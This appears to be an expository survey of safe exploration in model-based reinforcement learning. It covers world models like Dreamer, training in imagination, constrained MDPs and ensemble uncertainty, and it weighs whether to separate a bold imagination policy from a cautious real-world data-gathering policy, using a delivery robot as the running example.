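# Exploring in a Learned World Model While Gathering Real Data Cautiously

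## World models, training in imagination and the danger of exploring for real

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Its errors are harmless in a video game but can do serious damage when it drives a vehicle or moves a robot arm. To reduce this danger, the agent can learn a predictive model of its surroundings from recorded experience and do most of its practice inside that model, where a crash damages nothing. It still needs real data to keep the model accurate, so a further step is to use two decision rules, one that explores freely inside the model and a more cautious one that acts in the real environment and supplies the data.

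### The decision problem

The state of a mobile robot delivering parcels in an office building is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, which doors are open and where people are standing. Its action is what it does at a given moment, such as turning its wheels at certain speeds. Each action brings a new state and a reward, say 10 points for delivering a parcel and −0.01 for every time step that passes. A policy is the rule that turns the information the robot has into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The robot's camera cannot see around corners, so the robot never observes the full state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions so far.

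The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fall. With γ = 0.997, a parcel that arrives in 100 steps counts for about 74 per cent of its points, and one that arrives in 1,000 steps counts for about 5 per cent.

This sum does not yet include collisions. The designer could add a penalty for them, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that penalties rarely guarantee anything. It says that even at −100 per collision, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. For example, suppose a shortcut through a crowded lobby saves the robot 200 steps, worth 2 points, and leads to a collision once in 100 trips. The penalty then averages 1 point per trip, so the robot still gains 1 point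 on average by taking the shortcut.

The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps harm in a separate account. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a cost budget d. The agent looks for the policy π that

maximises the expected return R(π), subject to expected total cost C(π) ≤ d.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that both expectations depend on the environment's true dynamics, which an agent that is still learning does not know. A policy that stays within budget according to the robot's own model may therefore exceed it in the building. The budget also limits only an average. With d = 0.01 collisions per trip, a robot that makes 99 trips without a collision and hits somebody on the hundredth has stayed within budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to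 Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a second limit, on the cost of each action, which depends on how much budget and time remain.

### Learning a model and practising inside it

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state, the reward and sometimes the cost that follow from an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a probability distribution over the next state, next observation and reward, given the present state and action, with parameters that the agent fits to data. *DreamerNav*, a paper on indoor robot navigation, contrasts this with model-free reinforcement learning, which has no such model and works purely from interaction.

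Researchers also use the term "world model" more loosely, including for video generators. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, insist on a narrower sense, in which the model must predict how the future changes with the robot's actions. The narrower sense matters here because a policy cannot practise in a model whose predictions stay the same whatever the policy does.

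The modern line of work starts with David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018. Their agent had one network to compress images into a compact state, a second to predict the next state, and a small linear controller that learned inside the resulting simulation, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

An agent can use a world model when choosing an action, by simulating many candidate action sequences, executing the first action of the best one and then planning again. It can also train a policy on simulated experience beforehand, so that acting later requires no search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this second approach background planning and includes the Dreamer family of agents in it. The simulated experience consists of imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions that the world model generates without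 the agent acting in the real environment. Researchers call training on these rollouts training in imagination.

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced the first Dreamer, which begins with a few episodes of random behaviour and then cycles through three steps.

In the first, the agent condenses the recent images and actions into a compact internal state, draws an action from its policy, executes it, and adds the image, action and reward to a growing dataset. The 2019 agent also adds random noise to every action to give the data some variety.

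Next, the agent fits the world model to sequences from that dataset. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third version of the agent, DreamerV3. Its world model learns to reconstruct its inputs, to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to predict the next internal state before the corresponding image arrives. Imagination depends on this last ability, because no images arrive while the agent is imagining.

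The third step trains two further networks on imagined rollouts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that the actor will obtain from a given state. Starting from states in the stored data, DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps ahead. Sixteen steps would not take a robot across a building, so the critic's estimate stands in for everything beyond them. The agent combines the two sources by working backwards from the last imagined step, where it sets the return equal to the critic's estimate:

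Rₜ = rₜ + γkₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, kₜ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it ends, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much weight the imagined future gets relative to the critic. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to favour actions whose returns exceed the critic's estimates, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. In the 2019 agent the world model stays fixed during this step, so the step can't correct an actor that scores well because of errors in the model, a failure known as model exploitation.

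Then the cycle restarts with the newest actor. Apart from any added noise, the same network trains in imagination and gathers the real data. This helps the model, because if the actor has learned a trick that works only in imagination, it will try the trick in reality and fail, and the failure will enter the data. But a failure in reality can damage whatever is in the way.

The gain in efficiency is large. On 20 simulated control tasks, Hafner and colleagues reported an average score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best model-free agent in their comparison reached 786 after 100 million. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made sequence of lessons. It found a diamond in every training run within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time.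 In these runs, the player starts again in a new world after dying, an option that a delivery robot does not have.

### Where such agents stand in 2026

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that *Dreamer 4*, the successor, obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning purely from recorded experience, practising inside a world model and never in the game itself. This result matters for any plan to separate exploration from data collection because it shows a policy learning a long task in imagination from data it did not gather.

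Roboticists initially used world models to rank candidate actions. According to Hou and colleagues, the models now also serve as learned environments in which robot policies train by reinforcement learning, and some systems improve the model and the policy together. The DayDreamer project ran Dreamer on a physical robot.

Wang and colleagues compared 200 works on world models, dating from 2018 to June 2026, with what a conventional simulator offers. They conclude that world models can already replace such simulators for interaction and control in some scenarios, but cannot guarantee that physical laws hold or that long rollouts are reproducible. Only 6 of the 163 implementations in their collection let a user query the states of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Their survey concentrates on models that generate images and scenes, so it is a weaker guide to agents like Dreamer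 that imagine in compact internal states. Still, the lack of access to object states makes constrained problems harder. If a constraint depends on the distance between a robot and a person, and the model outputs only pictures, the designer has to recover that distance from the pictures. Zidan and colleagues list two older difficulties as unsolved: prediction errors that compound over a rollout, and the transfer of behaviour from simulation to reality.

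### Two kinds of uncertainty

Policy learning in a world model depends on the model's accuracy, particularly, as Zhu notes, for trajectories outside the training data. An agent that means to be careful therefore needs some estimate of where its model is unreliable, and it has to separate two reasons why a prediction can fail. The problem setting in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows both in one line:

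next state = f(state, action) + w

The function f is fixed but unknown to the agent, and w is random noise. Uncertainty about f is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it. Uncertainty from w is aleatoric and remains however much data the agent collects. The delivery robot cannot know whether someone will step out of an office in the next second, even after years in the same corridor, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the robot has never driven on polished stone, its uncertainty about how far it will slide is epistemic, and a few careful tests would remove it.

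A common way to estimate the epistemic part is an ensemble. The designer trains several world models from different random starting weights, often on different random samples of the same data, and measures how far their predictions lie apart:

u(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖mᵢ(s, a) − m̄(s, a)‖²

where mᵢ is the prediction of model i, m̄ is the average prediction and N is the number of models. Suppose five models predict the robot's stopping distance. On carpet, which fills the dataset, they give 30, 31, 30, 29 and 30 centimetres. On stone, which the data lack, they give 20, 45, 80, 35 and 60. The standard deviation, the square root of u, is about 0.6 centimetres in the first case and 21 in the second. Each model can also predict a spread of its own, and the average of those spreads estimates the aleatoric part.

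Ensemble disagreement works because training on the same data makes the models agree where data exist, but not necessarily elsewhere. They may still agree elsewhere, because five networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and a low u is then misleading. DreamerV3 trains a single world model, so it lacks this measure unless a designer adds it. Designers can use the measure for opposite purposes, either as a warning to avoid states where the model is uncertain or as an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching them.

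### Why agents explore, and what it can cost

An agent that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best can repeat a mediocre choice forever. Suppose the delivery robot has a route that takes 60 seconds. It has never used the goods lift, and its model predicts that the lift route takes 90 seconds when it actually takes 40. The robot will keep taking the 60-second route, so it will never collect the data that would correct the model.

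*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. Exploration is dangerous because the agent does not understand the consequences of these actions well. Common methods make no allowance for this. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks a random action, and R-max treats untried actions as if they were likely to bring high rewards. The paper adds that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a long period, could do greater harm than random ones. For example, a robot that moves its wheels at random will seldom drive down a staircase, but a robot following a sustained plan to find out what lies past the top step will.

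A bad action may do permanent harm by destroying the agent, trapping it in a state it cannot leave, or injuring people nearby. Even without such harm, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that every real attempt uses up time, equipment and energy, and often the labour of someone who supervises or resets the robot. A failure can also leave the robot in a position where it cannot continue its original plan.

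Engineers often deal with the problem by hard-coding rules against specific dangerous behaviours. A learning helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that it extends to an agent that runs a power grid. They also see reason for optimism, because avoiding danger often takes very little knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for instance, needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book about tigers is safer than buying a tiger.

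### The 2016 proposal

Amodei and colleagues list simulated exploration as a research direction. They reason that the more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. They suggest that an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then adopt a more conservative exploration policy in the real world. They add that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They also leave open how systems that alternate between learning and deployment can safely update a policy using simulated trajectories that imperfectly represent the policy's consequences.

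Two other suggestions on their list also rely on a model. An agent can explore freely within a region where it could recover from even the worst action, and use the model to check whether its next action would take it outside that region. Or it can restrict itself to actions from which a trusted policy could still recover, as a pilot may dive as long as there is enough height left to pull out.

The proposal is one paragraph long and includes no experiment. It builds on the simulators that roboticists were already using to train robots, which differ from learned world models in a way that affects how well the idea applies to them. Engineers can put a staircase in a simulator even if no robot has ever fallen down one, but a world model has to learn about staircases from its data. If a conservative policy collects that data and stays well away from stairs, the model's predictions about them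 will still be guesses.

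## What it means to separate the two policies

Dreamer uses the same policy to practise in its world model and to act in the real environment. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), if the world model closely reproduces the environment, the agent needs real interaction only to build and consolidate the model. A designer can therefore use a separate policy, with different priorities, to act in the real environment.

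### The definition

A designer makes two choices for each policy: what the policy should achieve, and how wrong it should assume the world model to be. The imagination policy and the data-gathering policy are separate if they differ in at least one of these choices. Many systems roughly fit a common template, in which the policy

maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(r + αu), subject to the expected sum of γᵗ(c + βu) ≤ d.

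Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, u is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty such as ensemble disagreement, and d is the cost budget. A positive α gives the policy an intrinsic reward for reaching states where the model is uncertain, while a negative α reduces its reward there, as if the model's reward predictions were too high. A positive β raises the predicted cost in those states, as if harm were more likely than the model predicts. So the designer can change the objective through r, d or a positive α, and can change the assumed model error through β or a negative α.

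Suppose the delivery robot can cross the building by a carpeted corridor or by a shortcut over polished stone, where it has hardly ever driven. For a trip along the corridor, its model predicts a total reward of 9.0 and 0.002 collisions, with a total uncertainty of 0.2. For the shortcut, it predicts a reward of 9.5 and 0.004 collisions, with an uncertainty of 4. The budget is 0.01 collisions per trip. For imagined trips, the designer sets α = 0.5 and β = 0, so the corridor scores 9.1 and the shortcut 11.5, and the robot practises on the shortcut. For real trips, the designer sets α = 0 and β = 0.002. The collision estimate, adjusted for uncertainty, is then 0.0024 for the corridor and 0.012 for the shortcut. The shortcut is over budget, so the robot drives along the corridor. Both policies use the same world model and the same budget.

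### What separation is not

An off-policy algorithm improves one policy with data that a different policy gathered. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that DreamerV3 is off-policy because its dataset includes data from earlier versions of its policy. But those earlier versions served the same purpose as the current one. Separation requires off-policy learning and also deliberately gives the two policies different purposes.

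Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, define offline reinforcement learning as learning from a static dataset, collected by one or more other policies, without further interaction. They note that off-policy algorithms can in principle use such a dataset but do badly on it, generally because they misjudge the value of actions that the data do not contain. Their method lowers the reward in imagination wherever the model is uncertain, which corresponds to a negative α. It needs this caution because no new data will correct the model's mistakes. An agent with a data-gathering policy can still check the model against new data, if that policy is bold enough to collect it.

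In sim-to-real transfer, engineers write a simulator by hand, train a policy in it and move the policy to a real machine. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) describes accurate simulators as extremely hard to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as pushing and grasping. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that a system that keeps exploring after release learns from data its designers control less well. With a learned world model, the data the cautious policy gathers affect the quality of the model the bold policy practises in. Ordinary sim-to-real transfer lacks this feedback loop.

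A safety filter is a program that checks every action an agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a separation, but of safety from performance. The filter handles safety, and the agent learns its task as if the filter were part of the environment. The analysis uses the largest set of states within which an agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter allows an action if every possible next state is in this set, and otherwise substitutes one that keeps the agent inside. The agent therefore stays in the set whatever actions it proposes during training. Because the filter changes only unsafe actions, every safe policy remains available. Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy learned behind the filter, when run with it,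 earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

Oh and colleagues' tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark produced no violations during training. But their proof requires the boundary of the safe set to be known in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar building does not know it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that filters in general can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. Oh and colleagues' agent also has no world model, so it cannot practise what the filter blocks. If a designer filtered Dreamer's real actions but let it practise unfiltered in imagination, the arrangement would meet the definition of separation, because the filter and the policy together form a more cautious policy than the one in imagination.

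### Degrees of separation

Systems differ in how much of the learned policy's own behaviour enters the dataset. When less of it does, Dreamer gets weaker correction from its own real failures.

The mildest version uses one policy but evaluates it under two sets of assumptions. ActSafe, the agent that As and colleagues built, considers only policies that stay within budget under the worst plausible model, and picks the one that could visit the most uncertain states under the most favourable plausible model. Strictly, this separates only the assumptions, because one policy still does both jobs and everything it does enters the data.

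Another option is to keep two policies and switch between them at run time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SOOPER. The exploring policy acts until the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches the budget, and then a backup policy takes over. The data can therefore include states that the backup policy would have avoided on its own.

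Two policies can also take turns on a fixed schedule. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXA, an agent that trains an explorer and an achiever inside one world model. The explorer learns to seek states on which an ensemble of models disagrees, then visits them in the real environment. The images it collects become goals for the achiever, which practises reaching them in imagination. The achiever's reward is either the similarity between its current state and the goal, or a learned estimate of how many steps away the goal is. LEXA can learn this estimate from imagined rollouts alone. The achiever also runs as many real episodes as the explorer, because these help to correct the model along the routes to its goals. LEXA separates the two policies, but neither accounts for safety. The schedule doesn't provide protection either,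 because the explorer acts on its turn even if the robot is in a dangerous position, such as at the top of a staircase.

Under full separation, the learned policy never collects data. Chen, Shi and colleagues study passive agents of this kind, which learn from another agent's recorded experience. *Dreamer 4* is another example. Data collection can still continue. Human drivers could keep steering the delivery robot and sending new recordings to the model while the learned policy practised only inside the model. Offline reinforcement learning is the special case in which collection has stopped.

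### Hard cases

Many policies choose at random among several good actions during training and take only the most probable one at deployment. This makes the deployed version more predictable, but it does not count as a separate policy under the definition because it has the same objective and assumes the same model error. It is also not necessarily more cautious. If the most probable action takes the robot over the polished stone, the robot will cross the stone on every trip once the randomness is removed.

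In the opposite case, a single neural network behaves as two policies. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) places a planner around one learned policy. The planner counts uncertainty against an action in the world model but in its favour in the real environment. This counts as separation because a policy is the whole rule that turns information into actions, and here that rule includes the planner.

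MoDem-V2, Lancaster and colleagues' robot system, is harder to classify because its arrangement changes over time. Its predecessor, MoDem, learned from a small number of demonstrations and then immediately began choosing actions by planning in its world model. On a real robot arm, MoDem exceeded the manufacturer's torque limits as soon as it started choosing its own actions, and it could not learn the task. Penalizing high torque did not solve the problem in simulation, because the agent learns from a penalty only after it has applied too much torque.

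MoDem-V2 first acts through a policy that imitates the demonstrations. The probability that it plans in the model instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a fixed number of steps. The separation is therefore temporary, and data collection passes entirely from the cautious imitation policy to the planner. The planner also lowers a plan's score when several separately trained value estimates disagree about it. Because the schedule is fixed, the handover goes ahead even if the model is still poor, and the penalty for disagreement is then the main remaining safeguard in the planner.

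### Four arrangements and the argument for the reverse

Here, a policy is bold if it seeks out or ignores uncertainty, and cautious if it treats uncertainty as a reason to stay away. The policy that explores in the learned world model and the policy that gathers real data can each be bold or cautious, which gives four combinations.

Plan2Explore, by Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, is bold in both places, since the policy that learns in imagination to seek uncertain states also carries out the search in reality. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, are cautious in both. Their agent, CAP, adds an uncertainty penalty to predicted costs, like the term βu in the template, and the policy it finds with these inflated costs also collects the next episode.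 The agent then adjusts the penalty by the rule

β ← β + η(real cost of the episode − d),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. An episode that goes over budget makes the agent more cautious, and an episode with room to spare makes it less so.

| | Bold in reality | Cautious in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold in imagination** | Plan2Explore: to learn a general model of an environment before anyone has set a task. | SOOPER: to improve on a safe but mediocre policy while staying within the cost budget. |
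| **Cautious in imagination** | COPlanner: to keep the policy away from the model's errors while gathering the data that would remove them. | CAP: to limit violations during training when the model is imperfect. |

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a bold imagination policy with a cautious data-gathering policy. COPlanner argues for the reverse. It holds that the agent should be careful in imagination, because a policy trained on wrong predictions learns the wrong behaviour, and should look for wrong predictions in the real environment, because real experience corrects them.

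There is a similar disagreement in imitation learning, where an agent learns from expert demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* (2024) argues for conservatism on the grounds that ordinary reinforcement learning explores more than imitation requires. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply that a conservative policy gathers data mostly where the model is already good. Their system, RECON, keeps the conservative policy for the task and adds an explorer. The explorer takes 150 of the 500 steps in a full episode and looks for uncertain states from which the main policy can recover.

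Much of this dispute depends on whether it matters more to use fewer real steps or to avoid harm. COPlanner aims to learn from fewer real steps, and its scoring rule contains reward and uncertainty but no separate term for harm. This is reasonable in a simulated benchmark, where an agent that falls only loses some reward and restarts. It is much less reasonable for a machine that shares a corridor with people. Even so, the objection that cautiously gathered data leave gaps in the model applies wherever the robot works, including places where bold exploration is unacceptable.

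### The case for separation in five premises

The argument for exploring boldly in the model while acting cautiously in reality rests on five premises:

1. Imagined mistakes harm nobody.
2. Much of what exploration finds can be found in the model.
3. The model is accurate where the imagination policy goes, or the agent knows where it is not.
4. A cautious policy can be identified before the environment is well known.
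5. The data that the cautious policy gathers suffice for further improvement.

If all five hold, the agent can discover better behaviour and keep improving while causing no more real-world harm than its cautious policy does.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it covers only the practice, not the later use of what the agent has practised. Once the designer lets the imagination policy act in the real world, its mistakes can hurt people.

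In support of premise 2, Zidan and colleagues report that internally generated experience can drive a substantial part of policy learning. One reason is that the world model is a neural network, so the agent can pass gradients back through each step of an imagined rollout to calculate how a small change to an early action would alter the value of everything that follows. A real environment returns only the outcome of the action taken. This makes practice in the model efficient, but premise 2 also requires the agent to discover something new, which is a separate achievement.

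The agent can satisfy Premise 3 either by having a good model of staircases or by knowing that its model is poor. The safety proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER rely on the second option. Both assume that, with high probability, the true environment lies within the error bounds that the model gives for its predictions. If the bounds are too narrow, the proofs no longer apply.

Premise 4 requires a source of knowledge. As and colleagues assume at least one policy that is safe from the start, and say it is unrealistic to ensure safety without any prior knowledge. They suggest a simulator or recorded demonstrations as sources, and Wendl and colleagues get their backup policies from simulators or recorded data. CAP assumes neither known dynamics nor a known safe region, but its first data come from a random policy, which would not be a cautious way to start in a building full of people. Ma and colleagues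 prove, for environments with finitely many states and actions, that a large enough penalty keeps every later policy within budget with high probability. They concede that this penalty can be so strict that no policy satisfies it, and in practice they use the adjustable penalty instead.

Premise 5 conflicts with premise 4, because a policy that avoids more also learns less. Barrington argues that a system loses little if it may never try certain extremely harmful acts, since they are very unlikely to be the best available and learning about them has little value. This is convincing for a ban on driving down staircases, but a policy that avoids everything uncertain gives up much more. It would also keep the delivery robot out of the goods lift, which is harmless and faster than its usual route.

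## What exploration in imagination can and cannot discover

Premise 2 is that an agent can find in its model much of what it would otherwise have to find by exploring the real environment. Whether this is true depends on what the agent is looking for. Exploration can mean searching for a better policy given what the model already implies, or acquiring facts that the model lacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning does both at once, since every trial in the real environment tests a behaviour and adds to the data. An agent practising inside a world model can only search for a better policy.

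### Why imagined rollouts contain no new facts

An agent fits its world model to a dataset D. Whatever is in the model comes from that dataset or from the designer, who chooses the network and may train it beforehand on recordings from elsewhere. For simplicity, let D include the designer's contribution too. To produce a rollout, the agent takes a starting state from the data, draws actions from its policy and calculates what follows, using random numbers that have nothing to do with the environment. The environment itself plays no part in any of these steps. So two buildings that yield the same data also yield the same imagined rollouts, even if a certain closed door hides a staircase in one and a storeroom in the other. In terms of probabilities,

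P(environment | D, rollouts) = P(environment | D).

Imagining a million trips therefore gives the agent no reason to change its estimate of what is behind the door.

In the stopping-distance example from the first section, the five models disagree as much after 10,000 imagined stops on polished stone as they did before, because nothing has shown which of them is closest. Training the models on their own rollouts would only teach them to reproduce their existing predictions. A single real stop of, say, 55 centimetres would give all five a real measurement to learn from.

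Rollouts can work out the consequences of what the model has learned. The rules of chess determine which moves win from any position, but a player still has to search for them. Similarly, if the robot has driven from the post room to the kitchen on one day and from the kitchen to the east wing on another, it can join the two trips in imagination into a route that no recording contains. It can then learn to brake later before each corner. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft, as in *Dreamer 4*, is a much harder case of the same kind. The recordings held enough information about the game for the agent to learn a policy by practising in the model. Premise 2 is strongest for tasks like these, where the agent has data on every part of the problem but has not yet worked out how to put the parts together.

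It might seem that the missing facts will turn up anyway, as the agent acts on its improved policy and collects more data. Control theorists studied this question in the 1970s. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, recount the results and point out that agents like Dreamer follow much the same procedure: fit the most likely model to the data, adopt the policy that is best in that model, act, and repeat. In 1974 Mandl showed that the model converges to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. Driving along a carpeted corridor would then have to reveal how fast the goods lift is. Without this unrealistic condition, as Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979, the model is only sure to become correct for the actions that the final policy takes:

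p∞(s′ | s, π∞(s)) = p*(s′ | s, π∞(s)) for all states s and s′.

Here p* is the true dynamics, and p∞ and π∞ are the model and policy the process settles on. The robot that keeps to its usual route because its model predicts that the lift is worse than it is is an example. Its predictions are right for every trip it makes, and further practice in the model leads it to choose the same route.

### The stairwell behind the door

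The same gap in the data can lead to a fatal accident as well as a slow route. Suppose the robot has recorded 500 hours of driving on one storey, and the door to a downward staircase near the post room has been shut the whole time. Then somebody props it open. Every open doorway in the recordings had a floor beyond it, so the model predicts a floor here too. The route through the door looks like a shortcut that takes 45 seconds instead of the usual 60.

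The agent now imagines this trip 100,000 times without a fall. By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate in the model is below 0.003 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not apply to the real building, where the robot falls on its first trip.

Bolder exploration in the model would not help, because the model predicts floor everywhere beyond the door, whatever speed or direction the policy tries. Tracking harm separately would not help either, because the model penalizes falling but never predicts a fall. More practice in the model only strengthens the policy's preference for the shortcut.

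An ensemble might help a little. If the view through the doorway is unlike anything in the data, one model may predict a floor and another a wall. Their disagreement shows that the agent lacks information about the place, but not that the place is dangerous, since a harmless glass walkway could produce the same disagreement. A cautious agent stays out, while one that seeks disagreement practises driving through the door.

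Now suppose the data also cover three stairwells elsewhere in the building. If human drivers always steered the robot past the stairs, the model can learn what a staircase looks like from above, but its prediction of what happens when the front wheels cross the edge is still a guess. If a few robots have tipped over an edge, perhaps on a test rig with a net, the model can learn that too, and it may then predict a fall at a staircase where no robot has ever fallen. If it does, the imagination policy will drive over the edge in the model, score badly and learn to turn back.

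This is the best case for premise 2, because the agent has identified a danger at a particular spot without going there. The information still came from real falls and from assuming that this staircase resembles the others. That assumption can fail if, for example, the steps and landing have the same carpet and look like one continuous surface on camera. Imagination also helps less when the staircase is out of sight. If 8 of the 10 doors with an exit sign in the data led to stairs, a good model will put stairs behind a new one in about 80 per cent of its rollouts. An agent trained on those rollouts will sensibly avoid the door, but it cannot learn from them whether this door is one of the exceptions.

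### Using imagination to choose what to observe

An agent can use imagination to learn facts indirectly, by working out where real data would be most informative. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) was an early system that did this. Its intrinsic reward is the disagreement among small networks that predict features of the next image. The agent can calculate this reward at every step of an imagined rollout, without a real image, and train a policy to maximize the total.

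In the stopping example, the reward for an imagined stop on stone is about a thousand times the reward for one on carpet. The policy learns to head for the stone, then does so in the real building. The new data bring the predictions closer together, the reward for visiting the stone shrinks, and the policy moves on. Many earlier curiosity methods rewarded an agent for surprise only after it had reached a new state, so the agent first had to get there by luck. Plan2Explore can plan a route to a place because it expects to learn something there.

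Optimistic World Models, the method that Mete and colleagues propose, changes the model's predictions directly. It adds a term to the loss that the world model minimises in training:

−α Σ Aₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − η Σ H(p)

The sums run over the steps of an imagined rollout. Aₜ is the imagined return minus the critic's estimate, so training raises the probability of transitions that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to worse ones. H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, and the second sum keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain. The model continues to fit real data, and α is only 0.0001, so the effect is small. It should be largest where data are scarce. If the data leave it unclear whether the goods lift is fast or slow, training shifts the robot's model towards fast, the policy chooses the lift, and the real trip shows how fast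 it is.

Here imagined rollouts change the model, but they provide no evidence about the environment. They bias the model towards predicting whatever would be rewarding if true, and real data must then confirm or correct those predictions.

The reported gains are uneven. On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each, Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.68 per cent and DreamerV3 averaged 97.45 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100. By the scores Mete and colleagues list for each game, Krull and Up N Down account for about 97 per cent of this difference. In Krull, the optimistic agent's average over the middle half of the runs was lower than DreamerV3's, so a few exceptional runs produced the gain. Games with rare rewards, where exploration matters most, support the method better. After 40 million samples of Private Eye, the optimistic agent scored nearly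 twice as much as DreamerV3. Too much optimism harms performance, and with α = 0.1 the agent did poorly on a balancing task with sparse rewards.

Nothing can be damaged in any of these games, but in the building the same loss would make the robot less safe. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance of a floor behind the door and a 40 per cent chance of a drop. The drop leads to poor returns, so training makes the model less likely to predict it. This optimism then leads the robot to go through the door.

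In both Plan2Explore and Optimistic World Models, the policy trained in imagination eventually acts in the real environment. SOOPER's exploring policy does too, until its backup takes over. Without that step, Plan2Explore would only identify places worth visiting, and Optimistic World Models would only produce untested optimistic predictions. If a designer lets only a cautious policy act in the real environment, information about riskier actions has to come from another source.

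### Bringing in knowledge of danger from outside

An agent can learn from an imagined accident only if its model can generate the accident and something marks the result as bad. Researchers have found ways to supply either the accident or the marking from an outside source.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) have an engineer specify which states count as violations, such as a walking robot lying on the ground. The engineer does not have to specify the earlier states that make a violation unavoidable, such as a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. When an imagined rollout reaches a violation, the agent treats that state as permanent and receives a reward of −C at every later step.

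The penalty works if C is large enough. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an unavoidable violation always happens within H steps. The most a doomed rollout can earn is r_max for H steps and −C from then on. The least a safe one can earn is r_min at every step. The safe rollout comes out ahead in every case if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any penalty C above 0.11 is enough. If disaster can take 100 steps to happen, C has to exceed 1.73, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

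A penalty can guarantee safety, but under strong conditions. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the model is calibrated, which here means that it predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent then judges each action by the worst state in the set. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action passes this test, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. The working algorithm, SMBPO, relaxes the worst-case rule and averages over an ensemble, because the strict version seemed to hold back exploration.

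Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that run, hop or walk, using imagined rollouts of ten steps. It performed as well as or better than several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. But its first data came from random actions, and every later episode came from the policy in training. The model therefore learned about falling from actual falls, and imagination reduced how often the robot had to fall again. This would not be enough at the staircase. An engineer can declare tipping over a violation, but if the model predicts a floor behind the door, the robot never tips over in the imagined rollouts and the penalty never applies.

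Engineers cannot always write down what counts as dangerous, though people often recognise it when they see it. ReQueST, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, shows imagined behaviour to a person, who labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of reward models learns from the labels. To choose what to show, the agent looks for a trajectory τ that maximises

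J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the world model and λ sets how realistic it has to be. J takes four forms in turn. It favours trajectories on which the reward models disagree, those with the highest predicted reward (which expose rewards given by mistake), those with the lowest (which bring up unsafe states), and those least like earlier ones.

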